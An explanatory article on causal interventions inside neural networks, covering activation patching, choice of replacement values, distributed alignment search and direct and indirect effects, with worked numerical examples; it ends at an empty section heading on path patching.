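# Causal interventions on the internal features of neural networks, and what happens when coupled variables are clamped

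## What it means to intervene inside a neural network

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one of the numbers it computes along the way, lets the computation continue, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. If the outputs differ, the output depends on that number. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what trained networks do in terms of their internal computations. Much of the work concerns language models.

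Reading a network's activations (the numbers or vectors it computes internally while processing an input) is easier than intervening on them. A researcher can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to recover some fact from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, gathers evidence against relying on such results. Probes detect what a network encodes, which may not be what it uses, and they reach high accuracy even on randomised embeddings.

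Overwriting a value inside a network directly tests whether the network uses that value. But a network's internal variables vary together on ordinary inputs, so changing one while holding another fixed can put the network in a state that no input produces. The meaning of the output in that state depends on how the network computes.

### The forward pass of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In the design that *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) lays out, it then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The result passes through a stack of layers, each with two components: attention, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ the vector at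 a given position is a running sum:

h⁽ℓ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + (all updates from layers 1 to ℓ)

Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Each token position has one, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) stresses that components have no other channel between layers or between positions. For example, anything layer 20 receives from layer 3 comes through the stream.

Only attention moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, while a causal mask blocks later positions (*DePass*, 2025). It turns these comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight and outputs the sum. If the weights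 are 0.9 on "Anna" and 0.1 on "the", the output is 0.9 times the value vector at "Anna" plus 0.1 times the value vector at "the". A researcher can therefore edit the attention pattern and the value vectors separately.

The MLP processes each position separately. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) writes it as two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix turns the vector into a list of hidden units, or neurons, the function pushes strongly negative values towards zero, and the second matrix turns the list back into an update for the stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

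Components receive a normalised copy of the stream. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its root mean square. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves out normalisation as an approximation, so that the stream can be treated as purely additive. This is reasonable for describing an ordinary run but risky for a large edit. Take a stream of only two numbers, (3, 4). Its root mean square is about 3.54, so the normalised copy is (0.85, 1.13). If we overwrite the 3 with 30, the root mean square rises to 21.4 and the copy becomes (1.40, 0.19). The second number is still 4 in the stream, but every component downstream now receives about a sixth of what it received before. The same happens at the output, because the logits are a sum of contributions from all components under one shared scale that depends on the whole sum, as *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes them.

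### A causal model with known equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each variable inside the model, which gives its value from the values of others. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies the idea to a network of three steps:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

The input X comes from outside, and the equations produce the hidden activations H1 and H2 and the output Y. For example, suppose f1 doubles its input, f2 adds 1 and f3 multiplies by 3. An intervention replaces one equation with another and leaves the rest unchanged.

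| Run on X = 4 | H1 | H2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| H1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| H2 set to 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 replaced by "half of H1" | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 added to H2 | 8 | 14 | 42 |
| H2 set to 9 | 8 | 9 | 27 |

Setting H2 to 0 leaves H1 at 8, because the edit affects only later computations. If we instead observed H2 = 0 in an unedited run, we could infer that H1 was −1 and the input was −0.5. The notation do(H2 = 0) distinguishes setting H2 to 0 from observing that it is 0.

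A neural network's code and weights specify the equations that govern it, whereas researchers in medicine or economics are still trying to find theirs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables exactly. There is also no noise to average away, since the input and the intervention together determine every activation. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in one sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model. But these facts are weight matrices and vectors of real numbers, which no human can follow, so researchers intervene to find a shorter description that is still true.

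A transformer has the same form as the three-step network, but with far more variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the causal model as a pair: the network, whose computation graph supplies the arrows, and a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts, which represents the behaviour under study. The network's equations determine what it would do in any internal state, but it ordinarily reaches only the states that those inputs produce.

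### Hard and soft interventions

A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, regardless of its inputs. Clamping a variable means setting it this way and holding the value throughout the run. A soft intervention replaces the function that computes the variable, so the variable still responds to its inputs, but differently. Asiaee gives setting a neuron to zero as an example of a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of units with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) as an example of a soft one. Activation patching, which copies in a value recorded during another run, is a hard intervention because the copied value is constant within the edited run.

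Much practical work fits neither definition. A common way to steer a language model is to add a vector, h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction and α the strength, so the new value depends on the old one. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses this method at depths from roughly 20% to 95% of a model. Geiger and colleagues widen the theory to cover operations that take a variable's old mechanism and return a new one, which they call interventionals. When someone sets the same variable twice, the later setting replaces the earlier one, and the order doesn't matter when they set two different variables. Interventionals need not follow these rules; for example, adding a vector twice doubles the shift.

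Often the target is a feature rather than a whole activation: a direction in activation space, or a unit of a trained dictionary, that researchers take to stand for one concept. If v has length 1, the amount of the feature in h is the dot product v·h, and the edit

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

brings that amount to c and leaves everything at right angles to v untouched. As an operation on the vector h this is not a hard intervention, since the result depends on h. As an operation on the single quantity v·h it is. So "hard" only has a meaning relative to a choice of variables, and the network's equations do not settle that choice.

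### One edit, or a clamp held through the run

Suppose the amount of a feature at some position is 2 after layer 10, layer 11 adds 3, and layer 12 subtracts 1. In an ordinary run, the amounts after the three layers are 2, 5 and 4. If a researcher sets the amount to 0 once, after layer 10, and the later layers make the same updates as before, the amounts are 0, 3 and 2, so the feature comes back. The later layers may well make different updates, though, since they now compute from an edited stream. Holding the amount at 0 after all three layers instead takes three hard interventions, the last two of which discard the updates from layers 11 and 12. The single edit tests the contribution of the state after layer 10, while the held clamp tests what the network does when the feature is missing throughout, even where a later layer would have restored it.

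Token positions raise the same issue. An edit at the fifth token can influence the ninth only through attention heads in later layers, and it can never influence the first four. A model adds a new position with each token it generates, so the researcher has to decide whether to repeat the edit at each one. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) repeated it, replacing the feature for the name Mike with a feature tied to the prefix "aqua" every time the Mike feature became active. The model then solved a word problem about the letters Aquaman writes and still reached the correct answer, 624 pages. This model had undergone extra training to make such exchanges cleaner, so the result does not show how an off-the-shelf model would behave.

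### Why internal variables move together

Two variables are coupled when ordinary inputs tie their values to each other. This can happen in at least four ways.

One variable may be computed from the other. In the small network, H2 is always H1 + 1, so the pair H1 = 8, H2 = 0 never occurs without intervention. Any intervention that gives the dependent variable a new value breaks this kind of relationship, because it removes the equation that linked the two. The break is harmless here because the output Y depends only on H2, so the edited run returns exactly what the network returns for the ordinary input −0.5, where H2 is also 0. It becomes harmful when a later computation uses both variables. This is the normal case in a transformer, because the residual stream carries each layer's input past that layer to the next.

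Or the two may share a cause. Geiger and colleagues give a small model that computes whether two input bits, A and B, are both 1. Its two neurons, which I will call N1 and N2, hold the bits in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees.

The four possible inputs give only four pairs of values for (N1, N2): (0, 0), (0.94, −0.34), (0.34, 0.94) and, when both bits are 1, (1.28, 0.60). Although neither neuron's value is computed from the other's, setting N1 to 0 when both bits are 1 produces (0, 0.60), a pair that no input gives. To switch off only bit A, a researcher would have to change both neurons, to (0.34, 0.94).

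Two features whose directions overlap are coupled even if no arrow connects them in the causal graph. A network that represents more features than its stream has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units of the first raises the reading along the second by 3. In an idealised linear model, Miller and colleagues derive an error bound in which the part due to the edit grows with the square of the shift times the summed squares of the overlaps. Here that product is 25 × 0.36 = 9. They also trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with and without a penalty on overlap. Overlap was greatest without the penalty, so features do not move towards right angles on their own.

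Finally, a network may store the same information in several places. An update that layer 5 adds to the stream is still in the sum after layer 6, unless a later update cancels it, and attention heads copy information to later positions. For example, a prompt might mention Paris early on, and a head in layer 8 might copy "France" to the last token. If a researcher overwrites the early position after layer 8, the last position still has its copy, so the two positions are now inconsistent and the answer may not change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as overdetermination, in which several pathways would each be enough to produce the same behaviour, and mentions the "hydra effect", where redundant pathways make up for a removed component. If an edit has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the edited variable plays no part.

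### Two meanings of consistency

Writers on interventions use the word "consistency" for two requirements that have little to do with each other.

One requirement is that clamping a variable at the value it already has must change nothing. In causal inference, this is called the composition axiom. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* states it as follows: if setting X to x results in W = w and Y = y, then setting X to x and W to w still results in Y = y. Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), proved that for models without feedback, composition is sound and complete together with one other axiom, effectiveness, which says that a variable set to x takes the value x. Epidemiologists have disputed whether the related consistency rule is an assumption that could fail when a treatment has side effects. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*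 argues that the rule is a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals and that warnings about side effects belong in the causal model.

The theorem reading is the right one for a network whose equations are all known, and it gives experimenters an easy way to test their code. They record an activation, write the same value back, and compare the outputs, as in the last row of the table above. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the tool has written a different value or written it in the wrong place. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the equivalent check for learned causal models, which is to apply a null intervention and measure the reconstruction error.

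Freezing a variable means clamping it at the value it had in an unedited run on the same input. Researchers mostly do this while changing another variable, to separate direct from indirect effects. The composition axiom often doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when a variable is clamped at the value it would have taken anyway, and the other change can alter that value. In the small network, for example, changing H1 from 8 to 10 would raise H2 from 9 to 11. Composition guarantees that clamping H2 at 11 has no further effect, but not that freezing it at 9 has none.

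That is where compatibility comes in, the other thing people mean by consistency: the values that the researcher sets and the values left alone could occur together on some ordinary input. An intervention can pass the identity test and fail this one. Zeroing N1 is an example, and patching can be another even though every patched value comes from a real run, because the values around it come from a different run. When the combination lies outside the states that the network ordinarily reaches, the edited state is a divergent one. How strict to be about this is a matter of judgement. Exact agreement with some natural state in every coordinate is too much to ask of vectors with thousands of entries, and most claims depend on only a few of the relations among them. (Geiger and colleagues also use "causal consistency" in a third sense, for a match between the mechanisms of two causal models.)

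### What an edited run reveals

Halpern shows that a causal model without feedback has exactly one solution for any setting of any of its variables, because its equations can be solved in order. A transformer has no feedback within a forward pass, so every intervention on it can be computed, even an absurd one. If a thousand neurons are set to values they have never taken, the network still returns probabilities for the next token, and nothing in the output indicates that the run was unusual.

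Strangeness is not in itself a fault in an intervention, because causal reasoning would be of little use if it were limited to what happens anyway. Halpern describes the edited model as an account of what would follow if some outside action gave variables values they would not normally have. In his example, a badly maintained car has an accident, and to decide whether the manufacturer is to blame, one considers the same car in good repair.

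An intervention gives an exact answer about the edited network, but the researcher usually wants to know about the unedited one. In the model with rotated neurons, when both input bits are 1, setting either N1 or N2 to 0 switches the output from 1 to 0. Each neuron holds a mixture of both bits, so it would be wrong to conclude that N1 holds one bit and N2 the other. The output is 1 only when a weighted sum of the two neurons equals exactly 2, so almost any disturbance switches it off. Both experiments correctly showed that the output is sensitive to both neurons, but they did not show what either neuron represents.

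This problem persists even though researchers have perfect control over the variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which patching part of an activation switched on alternate pathways and created an illusion of understanding. It also cites exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for random networks. The paper proposes more targeted interventions as a remedy for overdetermination.

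## Choosing what to change and what to put in its place

Most experiments of this kind are some form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the activations that carry the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that carry the language, but not those that carry the landmark, because both prompts share it.

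### The unit to edit

The largest unit researchers commonly replace is the whole residual stream vector at one position after one layer. The new vector's coordinates all come from one real run, so the relations among them are preserved. However, the new vector may not match the other positions, which may still hold copies of the old information. This edit can't show which component wrote the information, so researchers also patch the output of a single attention head or MLP. That output may then not match the stream it is added to. Single neurons, learned directions and dictionary features are smaller still. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the stream, moving to smaller units, and only then using path patching, which sends a change along one route between two components.

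Single layers often have small effects, so some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the corresponding sums. A sharp peak is therefore much stronger evidence about the whole window than about its middle layer.

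### Editing a learned subspace

Neurons are a poor unit when a network spreads a concept over several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns where the concept lies. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small causal model with meaningful variables, then picks one variable and one activation vector h that might contain it. An orthogonal matrix R rotates h into new coordinates. The edit combines a base run, which the researcher will change, with a source run that supplies the new value:

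h′ = Rᵀ[ m ⊙ (R h_source) + (1 − m) ⊙ (R h_base) ]

The mask m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The intervention rotates both vectors, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back.

Training changes R and leaves the network's weights alone. For each pair of inputs, the causal model gives the output that should follow if the chosen variable took its source value and the inputs otherwise stayed as in the base. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the edited network's output closer to that prediction. The score is interchange intervention accuracy:

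IIA = (pairs on which the edited network and the causal model agree) ÷ (all pairs tested)

The paper illustrates this with a version of the rotated two-neuron network from the previous section. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, its neurons are N1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and N2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2, and it outputs True when N1 + N2 exceeds 1.8. Suppose we hypothesize that N1 represents x1. On the base input (0, 1) the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94), and on the source input (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). Switching x1 to 1 in the base should give True. But replacing the base value of N1 with the source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs False. If we first rotate the neuron states by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), the state the network normally reaches on the input (1, 1). The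 sum is 1.88, so the output is True.

Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the rotated swap scores 100%. Swapping N1 fails only on the pair above, so the wrong alignment still scores 94%. The causal model predicts True for 4 of the 16 pairs, so an edit that always produced False would score 75%. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

Geiger and colleagues found subspaces for the two inner comparisons, with 100% accuracy, in a network trained to judge whether (w = x) = (y = z). With the original method, the researcher had to find the number of coordinates by trial. Boundless DAS, the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number. Both methods assume that each causal variable occupies a linear subspace, as Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* points out.

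### A worked example with two names

Much of the evidence about patching methods comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task. Name movers attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its logit, while negative name movers lower it. S-inhibition heads largely determine which name the name movers attend to.

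A matched prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The usual metric is the logit difference, LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John). Say it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one (invented round numbers). A researcher runs the corrupted prompt, writes in one head's output from the clean run, and gets −0.6. The normalised recovery score is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) ÷ (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (−0.6 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.4

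A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean logit difference in full.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient on its own to restore the behaviour, given everything the two prompts share. Noising tests whether the activation is necessary. The researcher runs the clean prompt, writes in the corrupted activation, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1.8, the head accounts for 1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2 of the gap. If each head just added its own amount to the logit difference, the two directions would give the same number. Here denoising gives 0.4 and noising gives 0.2, so this head's effect depends on what other components are doing.

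Sufficiency is also easy to overinterpret. A late activation already reflects the clean computation that fed it, so restoring it can bring back the answer even though many earlier components were needed to produce it.

A patch can get a middling recovery score even when it has broken the model. If it left both names equally likely, the logit difference would be 0, which scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

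The choice of corrupted token also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every technique found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

### What to write in

A matched prompt isn't always available. Swapping two names is easy, but finding a neutral counterpart for a whole style of reasoning is much harder. The alternatives to a matched prompt test different things.

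| Replacement | Question it answers | Couplings it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component wrote nothing? | Removes its constant contribution along with its signal, which also changes the scale of the normalised stream |
| Mean over many inputs | Does it matter that the component varies with the input? | Cuts its ties to the current input; the average of several coupled values may itself never occur |
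| Value from a random prompt (resampling) | Does it matter that the value fits this input? | Each value is natural, but it can contradict the rest of the run |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Which clean activations can repair a damaged input? | Upsets relations in every layer that reads the noise |
| Value from a matched prompt | Which components carry the difference between two prompts? | Mainly relations that involve that difference |
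| Optimal constant | How well could the model do without this component's information? | Cuts its ties to the current input, but picks the value that does least harm |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's activations. Dictionary features are an exception because they are zero when inactive. The mean can also be unsuitable, because it may be a combination of values that never occurs. If the activations of two neurons are spread evenly around a circle, for example, their joint mean is the centre.

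Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these values on one scale. They study neurons that help a model judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the asserted fact. If a neuron's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a(x′) − a(x), then writing in the value v gives a dose of

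λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that a dose of 0 sets it to 4 on both. Setting the activation itself to 0 gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which overshoots the "false" value, and λ = 2 on the false statement, which strengthens the "false" signal. Setting the activation to 0 is therefore a different intervention on each statement, and it doesn't remove the signal in either case.

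Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt. It can delete information that the model needed, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component with one constant, found by gradient descent:

a* = the a that minimises E[ L(M_a(X), M(X)) ]

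M(X) is the normal output on input X, M_a(X) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss between them. No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant a. Resampling, for example, averages the loss over many constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss for the best one.

In a test on IOI in GPT-2 small, the extra loss under the optimal constant was, for the median head or MLP, 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By this measure, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself rather than from the missing information. The loss under the optimal constant was 88.9% of that under matched prompts, and these two methods ranked components in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation).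 This supports using matched prompts where they exist and the optimal constant elsewhere.

An optimal constant is chosen for low loss, and the component may never actually take that value. Using one also doesn't make a poor explanation correct. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a circuit, a set of components that supposedly performs a task, makes the same mistakes as the full model. Replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants improved the agreement for some circuits on a code-documentation task, but large gaps remained on IOI.

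The replacement matters most when a researcher keeps only the circuit and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the prediction survived in 33% of cases when everything else was set to zero, and in 3% when it was replaced with values from other inputs. The paper explains that zeroing also removes the components that lower the answer's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model. When the researchers removed components instead of isolating a circuit, the results with zero, mean and resampled values differed by at most seven points.

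*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still uses mean ablation, partly because it produces more complete circuits than activation patching does. The paper acknowledges that a stricter test would let irrelevant components take any value they had in pretraining, and that this test was much harder for its circuits to pass.

### Noise or matched prompts, probability or logits

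Gaussian noise came into use with causal tracing, the method Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and looked for clean activations that restored the answer. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, once with noise of three standard deviations and once with a matched subject such as "The Colosseum". The restoring effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

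They then tested the heads of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts and flagged any whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They flagged different heads with noise than with matched prompts. With noise, head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) got a negative score, even though it helps with the task on clean prompts.

Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. A matched prompt kept this pattern with the names swapped, while noise split the attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered 1.04 of the logit difference with matched prompts but only 0.49 with noise. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that noise always inflates results, since matched prompts gave the sharper peak on some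 arithmetic tasks.

The same paper compared probability with logit difference as metrics. Probability does not rise in proportion to the logit difference. If only two names were possible, raising the logit difference by 2.4 would add 31 percentage points to the probability of "Mary" if the difference started at −3, but only 4 points if it started at 3. On the factual prompts with matched corruption, effects at the last subject token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Much of the last token's apparent importance therefore came from using probability as the metric.

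Probability also can't fall below zero. In the corrupted IOI runs the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, which missed the −0.027 threshold for flagging a harmful head. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and it did reveal the head. It doesn't detect components that raise both names' logits equally, but that is usually what one wants. KL divergence compares entire probability distributions, so it is the better metric for questions about the whole output, although it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

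Later work has mostly confirmed the case against noise. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that few researchers still used it, and that slightly weaker noise can leave the model able to answer anyway. Careful corruption doesn't always flatten a peak, and it sharpened one when Li and Janson kept causal tracing but replaced the noise with an optimal constant for the subject's embeddings. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% for any window under noise. For windows centred on layers 15–23, which probably matter little, the average fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

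Researchers have followed the advice on metrics less consistently. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, still scores attention heads by the change in probability. Researchers now commonly try more than one replacement method and report the results. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the same sets of heads under removal and under both directions of patching. Zhang and Nanda's results come only from patching clean activations into corrupted runs, in models of at most 6 billion parameters.

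### Causes that a single edit misses

Heimersheim and Nanda use two structures to show how much the direction of patching matters. In an AND structure, component C is active only if both A and B are, while in an OR structure it is active if at least one of them is. In both cases, all three components are active in the clean run and none are active in the corrupted run.

| Structure | Clean A into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run |
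|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No recovery, because B is still off | C switches off |
| C = A OR B | C switches on | No damage, because B is still on |

Noising finds A and B in an AND structure and misses both in an OR structure. Denoising does the reverse. It therefore makes sense to run both, but in a mixed structure they can both miss a component that matters. If C = (A AND B) OR D, restoring A alone doesn't turn C on because B is still off, and removing A alone does nothing because D keeps C on.

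In the OR case the clean output is overdetermined. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that any method that edits one component at a time will systematically miss such redundant causes. He separates this from preemption, where one component produces the output and a second takes over only if the first fails. The backup heads in IOI are the standard example of preemption. When a researcher ablates a name mover, other heads start to promote the correct name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, which makes the original head look less than a third as important as it is. Mueller adds that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where parallel causes usually add up and can therefore still be detected by editing one at a time.

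The direct remedy is to edit components jointly, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids searching them all by removing a known set of heads and then remeasuring the others. The resulting ranking of backup heads was stable under zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian replacements. Some behaviours may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living things from objects, repeated the search on what was left, and recovered almost nothing in four models, though the search could have missed a more diffuse backup.

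Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on. In their account, a "backup" is a counterweight that opposes the main signal in every ordinary run, in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the component appears to be helping. They predict that a component's contribution to the answer is linear in the dose λ, following own + γλ, with a negative slope γ for counterweights. Of 81 neurons and other directions in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On IOI, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

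Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across models. The half doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit as well, but a line would fit badly if the component didn't respond until the dose reached some threshold. An ordinary ablation tests only one dose, so it can't show whether the response is gradual or has a threshold.

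## Isolating one path by freezing the others

Patching an attention head affects everything that depends on it, so a change in the output may come directly from the head or through later heads and MLPs. Researchers separate these paths by freezing some of the variables in between. They took their definitions of direct and indirect effects from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for studying questions about medicines and discrimination in hiring.

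### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which the drug partly affects the outcome. Let Y(x, z) be the outcome with treatment x and aspirin dose z, and let Z(x) be the dose the patient would take under x. The treatment changes from a reference value x* (no drug) to x (drug).

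| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | Give the drug and let the aspirin follow |
| Controlled direct | Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z) | Clamp the aspirin at one chosen dose, with and without the drug |
| Natural direct | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | Give the drug, but freeze the aspirin at the dose taken without it |
| Natural indirect | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | Withhold the drug, but give the aspirin the patient would have taken with it |

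Clamping the aspirin blocks the route through aspirin, but the direct route has no variable to clamp, so there is no controlled indirect effect. Pearl solves this by withholding the drug and changing only the aspirin.

The natural effects are hard to measure in patients because they depend on what the same person would have done in a situation that didn't occur. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already described the natural direct effect, which they called the pure direct effect. They showed that the usual method, adjusting for the mediator, can be biased. Even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments, can't separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

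This difficulty does not arise in a network, because a researcher can rerun the same input as often as needed. For example, in a small network with A = x, B = 2A and Y = A + B, A is the cause and B is the mediator.

| Run | A | B | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| x = 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | +6, total |
| A at 3, B frozen at 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | +2, natural direct |
| A at 1, B patched to 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | +4, natural indirect |

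The last row is ordinary activation patching, so activation patching measures the natural indirect effect of the input change through the patched component. The pairs (3, 2) and (1, 6) never occur in an unedited run, where B is always twice A. This doesn't affect the decomposition while Y is a plain sum, but a single extra unit that responded to the mismatch would invalidate it.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. If we score recovery as 1, the total effect of the drug is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and freezing the aspirin at that level makes the drug useless. The natural indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin alone does nothing. But the controlled direct effect is 1 if we clamp the aspirin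 at a normal dose.

Pearl proves a relation that holds in every case:

total effect of x* → x = natural direct effect of x* → x − natural indirect effect of x → x*

The second term on the right is the effect of taking away only the aspirin from the treated patient. The patient then doesn't recover, so the term is −1, and the total is 0 − (−1) = 1. In the small network, the reverse indirect effect is −4, and 2 − (−4) = 6. The simple sum also works in the network because the network is linear, so reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect. The simple sum fails for the patient for the same reason that noising and denoising give different results for an AND structure.

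### Mediators in a language model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the natural direct effect (the part of the effect that bypasses a given neuron), they changed "nurse" to "man" but froze the neuron at its "nurse" value. To find the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and set the neuron to its "man" value. Over 2,873 sentences, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

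Vig and colleagues studied attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing "she" to "he" and patching the heads' attention weights. Patching ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, so a search that adds the most helpful heads first can reach the full effect before it has included every head that has an influence. When they patched the heads one at a time, the sum of the effects differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%. The total effect was also close to the direct effect plus the indirect effect. They found this surprising in a nonlinear model, and Pearl's theorem gives no reason to expect it on other tasks.

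An indirect effect of this kind includes everything a component does downstream, so it doesn't distinguish between two structures that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In mediation, A affects the output only through B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, while B takes A as input and boosts or cancels the signal. Patching shows that A and B both matter in either case. If we freeze B and change A, the output stays the same under mediation but changes under amplification. The small network above is an example of amplification, because freezing B leaves an effect of 2.

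### Path patching, pass by pass

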